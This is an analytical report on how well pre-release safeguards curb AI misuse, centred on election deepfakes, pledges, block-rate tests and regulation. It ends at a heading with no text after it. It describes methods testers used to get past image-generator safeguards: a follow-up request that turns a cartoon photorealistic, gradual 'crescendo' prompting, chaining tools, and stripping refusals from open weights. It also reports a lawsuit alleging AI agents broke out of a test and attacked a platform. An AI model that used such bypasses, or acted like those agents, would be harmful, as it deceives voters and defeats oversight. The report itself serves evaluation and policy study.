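# How well safeguards built in before release prevent the misuse of AI

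## What these safeguards are and how their effect can be measured

A pre-release safeguard is anything a developer does before release to make an AI model harder to misuse. Developers leave harmful material out of the training data, train models to decline certain requests, build filters that run while people use the product, and put marks in its output. Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to deceive, abuse or harm others. A chatbot that gives a voter the wrong polling date by mistake can also do damage, but such errors are not misuse and call for other remedies.

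Much of the public worry about AI misuse concerns elections. People fear deepfakes, which are realistic images, audio clips or videos made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. They also fear influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites a survey across eight countries in which 84% of respondents said they worried about people using AI to make fakes. According to GAO's *Malicious Use of Generative AI* (2025), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards in place. It is still unclear how much misuse, and how much harm, the safeguards prevent.

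### A request for a photograph of ballot fraud

A week before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a Gizmodo journalist asked two chatbots for a picture of an invented crime, in which a person outside a church in Duluth, Minnesota, empties a backpack of ballots into a trash can, with polling-place signs behind. The picture was meant to look like a security-camera still (Pearl, 2026, *ChatGPT’s Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*). Google's Gemini refused. OpenAI's ChatGPT drew the scene as a cartoon, then made it photorealistic when Pearl asked. The result looked a little staged, but Pearl found it plausible enough to watermark before publishing it at full size. A CNET reporter had earlier tried the same two steps with a picture of immigration agents at a polling place, and ChatGPT refused the second step.

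Work done before release could have stopped Pearl's request at several points. OpenAI’s *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document for the image model that the company released in September 2026, describes most of them. (Pearl does not name the version that drew the Duluth picture, and OpenAI’s *Deployment safety* index already lists a card for version 2.6.)

The earliest safeguard is applied before the model exists, when a developer can filter the training data so that the model never learns from certain material. OpenAI does some of this filtering with classifiers, separate programs that read or view content and flag or stop whatever breaks a rule. It names sexual material involving minors as one target. Filtering can do little about fake images of ballot fraud, because churches, backpacks, ballots and trash cans are all innocent subjects and only their combination is deceptive.

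Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, so a chatbot with this training may turn the user down in conversation. OpenAI also has a language model check each request against company policy, and requests that fail don't reach the image generator. If a request passes, a monitoring model examines the text and any uploaded pictures that enter the generator. The same model examines the finished image before the user sees it, because a harmless-sounding request can produce a harmful picture.

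On 20 October 2026 OpenAI added a milder measure to these blocks. Requests for images that depict election interference, or that may discourage voting, now produce cartoons, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Pearl reports that the company's head of elections told CNET the aim was to "degrade the evidentiary value of an image". ChatGPT was already in wide use when OpenAI introduced this rule. Companies keep adjusting the same filters for as long as a product runs, so safeguards built before release are hard to separate in practice from those added later.

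Some safeguards let the picture through but try to make it recognisable as AI-generated. Provenance metadata is signed information attached to a file that records how the file was made, and the best-known format is the C2PA standard. A watermark is a visible or hidden mark in the content itself. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata to its images and embeds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. Neither would have kept Pearl from getting the picture, but they could later help someone else judge whether it is real.

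Developers support these measures with red-teaming and safety frameworks. Red-teaming means trying to make a system do what it should not, and developers use the results to repair their filters. A safety framework is a company's published set of rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. Under its framework, OpenAI tracks risks from biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Election deception is not on that list, so a model's ability to fake evidence of ballot fraud would not trigger any of the framework's thresholds.

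All of this assumes that the company runs the model on its own computers. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A user who runs one can leave out the checks on requests and finished images, and can retrain the model to undo its refusals.

Pearl got past the cartoon rule with one follow-up sentence. GAO describes a more gradual method, which it calls "crescendo", in which the attacker moves towards harmful content in small steps that each look benign. A tool that passes one check may also fail the next. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute that tested the major chatbots in 2026, gave Hendrix (2026) an example in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. Norden's team asked chatbots to write a hundred prompts for deceptive election images. Most refused, but Grok, from Elon Musk's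 company xAI, wrote them. Using those prompts, the team got at least some deceptive material out of every tool it tried.

Stricter checks lead to more over-refusal, which means declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. Gemini's flat refusal would have applied to a satirist as well as a fraudster, as Pearl points out, so Google's choice prevents some satire. OpenAI chose cartoons to leave room for illustration and social commentary, but this leaves a half-finished fake that a user can try to complete.

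### From pledge to harm

A long chain connects a company's good intentions to a voter who is not deceived. The company makes a pledge, often jointly with its competitors. It builds a safeguard to honour the pledge. The safeguard changes how the model behaves. The model's behaviour changes what people make with it. What they make spreads, or fails to spread, and some of what spreads does harm. Evidence about this chain comes at four levels:

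- Adoption: the company has announced or installed the safeguard.
- Test behaviour: the model obeys the safeguard when testers send it requests.
- Misuse: people deceive or abuse others with the system less than they otherwise would.
- Harm: fewer people end up misled, humiliated, threatened or kept from voting.

Writers on the subject often treat evidence for one level as evidence for another. Frazier (2025), in *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, credits the AI companies' voluntary measures with part of the calm of 2024 and wants governments to extend them and make them compulsory. The essay relies on reports from the companies themselves, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI, that bad actors had little or no success. Those reports are decent evidence that the companies adopted safeguards and caught some misuse, but they cannot establish that the elections would have gone worse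 without the safeguards. A calm election is equally consistent with the safeguards working, with few people attempting misuse, and with the fakes persuading nobody.

A safeguard that a company has adopted may not work every time, even within a single product. OpenAI's cartoon rule was a week old when the reporter Pearl got around it with one sentence, though the same trick had failed for a reporter at CNET.

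Testers usually summarise behaviour as a block rate, the share of harmful requests in a test that a system refuses, stops or makes harmless. According to OpenAI's system card, the main Images 2.5 model produced a safe image for 90.4% of political prompts written to provoke violations, filters blocked another 9.2%, and an unsafe image got through in 0.35% of cases, a block rate of about 99.6%. The previous version had let 1.06% through, though OpenAI did not consider the difference large enough to be statistically significant. In late October 2026 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested OpenAI's new image generator. *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that the generator produced images conveying false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases, a block rate of 20% at most.

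Both figures can be right. OpenAI counted violations of its own policy on a fixed set of prompts it had designed, while NewsGuard counted pictures that supported false claims about candidates, whether or not the policy allowed them. A block rate depends on both the model and the prompts, so using a different list of prompts can change it from nearly all requests to one in five.

Neither figure describes real users. OpenAI cautions that its test prompts do not represent how often such requests arise in ordinary traffic. The Next Web reports OpenAI's figure of more than 3 billion images a week across its image tools. Multiplying that total by a test's failure rate would not give a meaningful estimate of misuse, because the total does not show how many users meant to deceive anyone.

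Counts from real use also have gaps. *ChatGPT Rejected 250,000 Image Generation Requests of US Election Candidates* (PetaPixel, 2024) reports OpenAI's estimate that ChatGPT turned down more than 250,000 requests for pictures of five leading politicians, including Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, in the month before the 2024 US election. This shows that the safeguard was active and that users triggered it. But the count does not separate requests for propaganda from harmless ones, and it treats a user who gave up after a refusal the same as one who then got the picture from another website.

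Misuse need not cause harm. In June 2026 a picture of a blue-haired person holding a sheaf of papers at a California ballot box circulated on X, Facebook and Threads as proof of fraud. Three days after the posts, the fact-checking site PolitiFact published *Image of a blue-haired person does not show ‘California voter’ committing fraud* (Tuquero, 2026), which traced the picture to a Google AI tool by the Gemini logo in the corner and the hidden SynthID mark. Someone had made the fake with a mainstream product and others had spread it as real, but it is unknown how many people believed it or whether any of them acted on the belief. *Don’t Panic Yet* gives general reasons to expect modest effects: persuasion is difficult, audiences are hard to reach, and other forces in politics outweigh AI content. If those reasons hold, even a total failure of the safeguards might do limited damage to an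 election, and it would be hard to show that a safeguard had prevented such damage.

### A simple model of harm avoided

Some arithmetic shows how far a block rate can stand from the harm it prevents. The model below is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented:

harm avoided = N × s × b × (1 − d) × h

N is the number of attempts to make a harmful item, counting one attempt per user. The share of those attempts aimed at safeguarded systems is s, and the chance that the safeguards block the user is b. The share of blocked users who then get what they wanted from another model or tool, which is called switching, is d. The harm each item does is h.

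Suppose 10,000 people try to fake a picture of ballot fraud, and 70% of them, or 7,000, use a safeguarded system. The safeguards block 80% of these, or 5,600 people. If 60% of those blocked get their picture elsewhere, 3,360 succeed and 2,240 do not. The safeguards have then prevented 22.4% of the 10,000 pictures, although they block 80% of the people who try a safeguarded system.

People also try again. If each user may try three times, and each try has an independent 80% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 0.8³, or 0.512, and the share prevented drops to about 14.3%. Real tries are not independent, so b can be higher or lower than 0.512. It stays near 0.8 if users repeat the same request and the filter always catches it. If a user learns from each refusal, as Pearl did from the cartoon, b can fall well below 0.512.

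| Case | s | b | d | Items prevented, of 10,000 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2,240 | 22.4% |
| Three independent tries | 0.7 | 0.512 | 0.6 | 1,434 | 14.3% |
| Safeguards that never fail | 0.7 | 1 | 0.6 | 2,800 | 28.0% |
| Half as many blocked users switch | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 3,920 | 39.2% |
| Fewer users start with a safeguarded system | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1,280 | 12.8% |

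With these numbers, a flawless filter raises the share prevented by less than six percentage points from the starting case, while halving the rate of switching raises it by almost seventeen without improving the filter. The block rate still matters when it is low. The share prevented is about 28% if b is OpenAI's 99.6%, but 5.6% if b is the 20% that NewsGuard's test implies.

The formula compares a model that has safeguards with the same model without them. Comparing the safeguarded model with having no model at all can lead to the opposite conclusion. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) makes this second comparison with an "uplift model". The developer first estimates the risk if the AI assistant were never deployed, based on how much time an attacker would need and how willing novices would be to spend it. The developer then estimates the risk with the assistant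 deployed, reduced according to how well the safeguards perform in tests, and subtracts the first estimate from the second.

In this invented example, the measured effect depends on the baseline. The 7,000 users make 7,000 fakes without safeguards and 4,760 with them, so the safeguards prevent 2,240. Had the companies never released those systems, and had the same 60% of users found another tool, they would have made 4,200, so the release adds 560 even with safeguards. A company and a critic could therefore report different effects and both be accurate.

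The formula treats N as fixed, but some people never try because they expect a refusal or fear losing their account, and they are missing from any count of blocked requests. It also treats an item made after switching tools as equal to the original, although the second-choice tool may produce a worse fake or require an hour of work. The uplift model handles this better because it measures safeguards by how much time they add to an attacker's work. The term b does not cover watermarks and metadata, which help, if at all, by lowering h.

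The biggest simplification is the single value of h, because harm depends on reach and a few items may collect most of the views. Preventing 22.4% of the items could therefore prevent nearly all of the harm or almost none, depending on which items they are. The effect may well be small, because the users who persist and switch are likely to be the ones with a plan for the picture, while those who give up may have been only curious. The calculation also omits over-refusal. A full accounting would subtract the value of the satire, journalism and teaching material that the same filters blocked.

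### Finding out what would have happened otherwise

Every claim that a safeguard prevented misuse depends on what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers look for a situation that resembles it.

The cleanest comparison runs the same model with and without a safeguard. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), which covers an earlier image generator, reports an automated test of this kind, built from thousands of conversations in which red-teamers had attacked the system. With filters on prompts and outputs alone, 4.5% of the results were unsafe. When the chat model could also refuse requests, 2.9% were unsafe, but the share of legitimate requests wrongly refused rose from 5.9% to 14.4%. Since everything else stayed the same, the added layer must have cut the remaining unsafe output by about a third and more than doubled the wrongful refusals.

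This design can measure b with some precision but provides almost no information about d, because test prompts don't show whether a refused user would give up, rephrase the request or go to another website. A developer could in principle withhold a safeguard from a random group of real users and observe what they made. But this would give some of them a tool for abuse, and the developer still could not track those who left.

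A sudden policy change, such as OpenAI's cartoon rule, offers a natural experiment. The Brennan Center tested image generators in the spring of 2026 and ran the same prompts again in October. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that ChatGPT occasionally produced realistic fakes in the first round and consistently drew cartoons in the second. The other generators serve as a comparison group. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real safety improvements at only one of the six companies, so a general drift towards caution cannot explain the change at OpenAI.

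That settles a question about test behaviour, but the same date is much less helpful for measuring misuse, because other things change at the same time. The rule took effect two weeks before election day, when demand for pictures of ballot fraud was presumably near its peak, so the number of fakes in circulation might have risen after 20 October even if the rule worked perfectly.

Larger studies have the same problem. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examines 22 events in the governance of deepfakes, from a Texas law to the EU's AI Act, and compares a measure of deepfake risk before and after them. Measured risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations after a TikTok policy of August 2020, but did not clearly change after the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Around the first wave of laws and platform bans, it rose by one standard deviation. Lawmakers act when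 a problem is growing, and it may keep growing for a while whatever they do, so this rise is weak evidence that the laws and bans made deepfakes more of a risk.

A partial remedy is the synthetic control, a weighted blend of comparison groups chosen because together they closely tracked the affected group before the change. The estimated effect is the gap that opens between the blend and the affected group afterwards. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) applies the method to posts and new contributors on a forum for sexual deepfakes. The researchers also ran the analysis on groups that no policy had touched, to see how large a gap chance alone produces. When they moved the assumed date of the change to a British compliance deadline in March 2025, they still found the main effect. This gives more confidence that the effect is real, but because it appears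 under more than one date, it can't be firmly attributed to any one policy.

Testers can compare companies at any time by sending the same requests to several products and seeing which ones comply. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, tried 40 prompts on each of four image generators in early 2024, including one for ballots in a dumpster, and got election disinformation in 41% of the 160 runs. Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) sent prompts based on media coverage of the candidates to three platforms every week for the last three months of the 2024 campaign. They found little consistency between platforms or within each one over time, and Stability AI's responses changed abruptly two weeks before the vote. A ranking of companies based on a single day's tests may therefore be out of date by the following month.

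A more serious difficulty is that users move between the companies being compared. Suppose a strict company and a lax one start with the same number of would-be forgers, and those the strict company turns away go to the lax one. Fakes then fall at the strict company and rise at the lax one, so the strict company's safeguards appear to have a large effect even if the total number of fakes has not changed. Testing one product at a time also misses users who combine tools. Ahmed writes that when the Brennan Center asked the image generator Runway for a scene of someone tampering with mail ballots, Runway replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. A tester could fairly score that as a block, but the team then uploaded the picture to Gemini, which put the ballots back when asked.

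## Company pledges and whether they were kept

The companies behind the main image generators had promised to guard against deceptive election content well before the tests described above. AI developers have signed three joint pledges since 2023, at the White House, a security conference in Munich and a summit in Seoul, but none carries a penalty for breaking it.

A pledge can change what a company does even if breaking it carries no penalty. Journalists and campaigners can check whether a company has kept a public pledge, and the company may lose customers or staff if it falls short. Signing together also helps companies agree on shared standards, such as a common format for provenance metadata, which is of little use to a company that adopts it alone. Governments add pressure because officials who ask for a pledge can usually threaten a law. The companies that signed commitments at the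 White House said they would keep them until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can sign a voluntary commitment and then change nothing, carry out only part of it, or act in ways that outsiders cannot check. Vague wording makes all of this easier, since nobody can prove that a company failed at "protecting children" if the document never defines it. Signing may also persuade the public that the company has acted. The paper also gives the case for voluntary measures, which let companies try different methods, aim at something other than minimising legal risk, and follow one set of practices across countries whose laws differ.

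### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023. Eight more signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. All made essentially the same eight commitments. The ones most relevant to misuse cover red-teaming, marks on AI-made audio and images, public reporting on a model's abilities and limits, and security for model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. Anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards, as users of open-weight models can.

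Wang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text. They searched each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024 and gave a point for each indicator they found enough evidence for. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

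The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The average for red-teaming was 35%, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented tests that covered every area of risk in the commitment.

Model weight security had the lowest average score, which is 17% in the paper's summary but 22.9% in the body. The gap appears to come from Palantir, because the summary lists it among eleven companies with no points, while a table gives it all three points.

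A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish what they did, and they have good reason to keep the details of their weight security secret. Some companies that scored zero may therefore have decent security. Other scores are too high. Watermarking and provenance had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models received the points automatically. Among the eight that do make them, the average was 84%. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that undermined it.

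Nor does any indicator measure misuse or harm, so even a perfect score would be evidence of adoption only.

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, so extra time explains little of the gap, and the kind of company seems to matter more. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already suited the commitments better, and their figures partly support this. Six of the seven early signatories were also the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and those six averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, was not a member and scored 37%, below the later group's average.

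The companies give a more favourable account. In 2024 *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, there was evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence that companies shared information or encouraged outsiders to report flaws. The researchers dispute some of the companies' public claims. Meta, for example, counted the documents it publishes about its models as information sharing, but the researchers gave credit for that commitment only if a company shared something beyond its public disclosures. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it says it took, which gives critics specific claims to check.

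### The Munich accord on elections

The pledge most directly about elections, the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), dates from February 2024 and gives companies wide discretion. Signatories are "seeking to" detect deceptive content on their platforms and "working toward" attaching machine-readable marks "as appropriate". Their commitments run only "through 2024", and the accord excludes research models and tools meant mainly for businesses.

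The accord's goals include "reasonable precautions" against the creation of deceptive content, but none of its eight steps mentions refusing a request. The closest is a promise to assess models for risks in order to improve controls. A company could arguably have followed the letter of the accord while offering an image generator that drew whatever users asked for, as long as it studied the risks, worked on marking the images and carried out the other steps.

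The definition of deceptive content is also narrow. It covers convincing fakes of candidates, election officials and "other key stakeholders", and false information about when, where and how to vote. Pearl's picture of a stranger dumping ballots in Duluth would fall outside it unless an invented voter counts as a key stakeholder.

A year after the signing, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) compared the eight commitments with what the 27 signatories reported about themselves. About 85% gave some information to Senator Mark Warner, who wrote to them in May 2024. Fewer than half contributed to the progress updates on the accord's website that September, and only twelve answered the Brennan Center's own request in December. Across these three opportunities to report, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments.

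That figure covers the commitments companies wrote about, whether or not they kept them. The Brennan Center rated each answer as meeting, partly meeting or not meeting the commitment, and accepted every factual claim as true. Its methodology appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), attributes 65.5% of the "not met" ratings to companies that sent no report.

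Google's rating for public education depended heavily on how specifically it described its work. Its website update described media literacy in general terms and received a partial rating. Its letter to Warner received a full rating because it named a €25 million investment and information panels for voters. Nothing suggests that the work itself differed between the two documents.

The accord gave outside groups no way to audit companies' claims and set no common measures of progress. X could reply that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation without describing any specific action.

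Some companies reported specific steps. In the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024), ElevenLabs, which makes voice-cloning software, describes automated tools against clones of major candidates' voices and records that let it trace a clip to the account that made it. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, changed its rules in April 2024 and took action against projects designed to make disinformation or sexual fakes. LG AI Research presented an assistant for LG Group employees as progress, although the accord excludes business tools. LG was also one of only six companies that responded on all three occasions, so regular reporting doesn't guarantee relevant reports. The Brennan Center still values the better replies as a form of public accountability when many governments require none.

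The accord's commitments ran out at the end of 2024. Two weeks before the 2026 vote, senior lawmakers were still urging AI developers and social media companies to strengthen their safeguards against deceptive AI content (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*).

### Seoul and the promises that companies took back

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to develop safety frameworks for severe risks and to be more open about how they manage those risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a recent check on that promise. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, and it uses the index to create what it calls "reputational pressure".

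The institute's staff collected public documents and survey answers on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and arranged them under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts each gave grades from A to F in the domains closest to their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades. Five of the nine companies had published a framework. The table shows which ones had, which companies signed at Seoul, and how each was graded for current harms.

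| Company | Signed at Seoul | Published framework | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, as Google | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | F |
| Z.ai | Yes, as Zhipu.ai | No | C− |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | C− |
| DeepSeek | No | No | D− |

Five of the seven signatories have a framework, and neither of the two non-signatories does. This difference is weak evidence that the pledge worked, because both non-signatories are Chinese and work under different laws. The institute also notes that the five companies published and updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU.

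Whether a company has a framework is also a poor guide to how its products behave. xAI has one but failed on current harms, while Alibaba Cloud has none and received a C−. The current-harms grade covers safety benchmarks, protection against retraining that removes a model's refusals, watermarking, and each company's record of incidents. It also covers user privacy and military work, so it only partly measures resistance to misuse. One reviewer called it "not a fully representative assessment of current harm".

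The index has other weaknesses. The institute cannot verify what companies tell it, and it gives them credit for answering its own survey and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be made safe.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each pledged to pause on their own if a model approached certain red lines. In its harshest finding, the Future of Life Institute reports that all four have since weakened or voided that pledge, in some cases by making it depend on what competitors do. The pledges covered severe risks rather than election fakes, and OpenAI had already removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. Still, the changes are direct evidence that a company can rewrite a voluntary promise when competition makes it hard to keep.

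Companies continue to sign new pledges. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed a two-page accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: the company's own safety controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of the board. The outside auditor fills a gap in the earlier pledges. But the accord names only cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems as risks, so an auditor could approve a company's controls without considering political deepfakes. The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding.

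Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But in June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to suspend an Anthropic model within days of its release. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, sees this as an implicit threat to other developers and argues that a programme is voluntary "in name only" if the government punishes companies that do not comply. Such pressure may make companies sign, but it does not help the public see what they do afterwards.

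### When the rules bind

Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the duties in the EU's AI Act apply either way. The code gives signatories a way to show that they meet those duties. According to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), the code had 29 signatories in February 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

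The EU code is more specific than the American pledges. The White House text uses the phrase "empowering trust and safety teams". The EU code requires a developer to decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance, and to give those people adequate staff, money and computing power. This commitment still leaves room for argument, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a report on how to interpret it.

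The larger change is that companies can now be penalised for falling short. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand information, test models, order companies to reduce risks, have models withdrawn from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. The Commission says it will normally try technical discussions with a company first. Models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

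These rules could also cover some political misuse. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists "harmful manipulation" among the large-scale risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. A large enough influence operation might qualify, though a single fake photograph probably would not.

Evidence on compliance is thin so far. The Commission says that most of the relevant developers have signed the code and are implementing it, but it gives no company-by-company results. OpenAI explained how its practices match the code days before enforcement began (Daws 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), which covered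 cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Because the regulator can compel answers, it may eventually learn what Wang and colleagues could not find in public documents, but the answers need not become public.

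California's SB 53 turns part of the Seoul promise into law. Since 1 January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a safety framework and to send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) says the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and defines a "large" developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million.

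California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, such as failing to publish a framework or to report a critical safety incident. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* adds that employees can sue if their company retaliates against them for raising concerns. But the law mainly addresses catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents, according to Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53*, so, like OpenAI's own framework, it has little bearing on election fakes.

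No study of compliance with SB 53 appears to have been published, and California's most prominent case against an AI developer relies on older laws. On 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over autonomous AI agents that had broken out of a test and attacked the platform Hugging Face. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance. The penalty for unfair competition is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum.

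The agents acted without a human attacker, so this was not misuse in the sense used here, but the case still matters for pledges. If the state wins its claim that OpenAI misled the public, companies will face a legal risk when they overstate their safety practices, even in voluntary statements. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents of lost control, then acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. If that is true, studies that rely on companies' own accounts, such as those by Wang and colleagues and the Brennan Center, may miss a great deal.

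### Would the companies have acted anyway?

Keeping a pledge changes nothing if the company had already planned to do the same thing. The studies of the White House and Munich pledges were not designed to detect this. Wang and colleagues used an AI search tool to look for further evidence of what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, about half a year before any company signed. A safeguard introduced that spring could therefore count toward a company's score.

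The companies' own reports also mix old and new measures. In the AI Elections Accord update, Meta cites its rule that political advertisers must disclose their use of AI, which it had applied since January 2024, the month before the accord, and the watermarks it had added to its AI images since 2023. GitHub's rule change is more likely to have resulted from the pledge, because it came two months after the signing and GitHub linked it to the accord, though signatories have an interest in presenting their decisions that way. OpenAI's cartoon rule is less likely to have resulted from the pledge, because the company introduced it almost two years after the Munich commitments had expired.

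A proper test of a pledge's effect would score signatories and similar non-signatories before and after it. In a hypothetical example, signatories' scores rise from 40% to 60% while non-signatories' scores rise from 35% to 50%. Signatories would probably have gained 15 of their 20 points without the pledge, so the pledge would account for the other 5. Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, at a single point in time.

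Researchers could still use old documents to try to estimate some of the pledges' effects. Apple signed the White House commitments a year after the first group, so researchers could score it before and after July 2024 and compare the change with that of companies whose signatory status stayed the same. Finding the documents would be laborious because companies often remove them from their websites. For future pledges, Wang and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy, in which each company publishes a report six months after signing that describes what it did and helps to show what it changed. Outsiders would still have to check those reports. Even a before-and-after comparison could overstate a pledge's effect, because a company may sign when it is already about to adopt the safeguards for other reasons.

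## Testing for risk before release and deciding whether to release

The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul matter most shortly before a release, when a company must decide whether to offer a nearly finished model to everyone, restrict it or hold it back. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the procedure in detail, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes much the same one.

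### The steps of a release decision

A company first chooses which risks to test for. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible route to causing harm, and there must be a way to measure it. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. A fake photograph of ballot fraud would fail at least two of these criteria, because forgers could already make one in 2021 and it would not kill thousands.

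Testers then measure what a determined attacker could get the model to do. They use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools. Automated tests come first, and experts may follow with slower studies. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since users may later find better tools or prompts. A company can skip the tests by deciding that a model falls outside the rules. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because it did not count the model as "frontier", the industry's word for the most advanced systems.

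At OpenAI, test results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. A model reaches the "High" level in biology, for example, if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. Google adds an earlier "alert threshold", which triggers a review before a model becomes dangerous. These thresholds cover what a model could contribute to a disaster, not the combined harm of many small abuses, so a model that helped a million people deceive others could stay below all of them.

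If a model crosses the threshold, the company must show that its safeguards hold, and red-teamers try to break them. According to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested GPT-4o before its launch. They tested snapshots from different stages of training, so some of the versions they attacked differed from the one released. They also could not try as many approaches as millions of users will. AI Lab Watch objects in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI generally does not say how certain it must be that a safeguard works, which leaves the company free to accept weak evidence.

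OpenAI's advisory group can recommend release, more testing or stronger protections, such as limiting access to trusted users. The company's leaders make the final decision and may overrule the group. Google also leaves the decision to its own governance bodies, and Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the limited accountability to outsiders.

Both companies also take their competitors into account. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change, finds no meaningful increase in overall risk and stays more protective than the rival. Google considers what other public models can already do when it estimates how much risk its own release would add. This makes sense for a single release, because an attacker who can use the rival's model gains little from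 a second one. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful company lowers the standard for the rest.

### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

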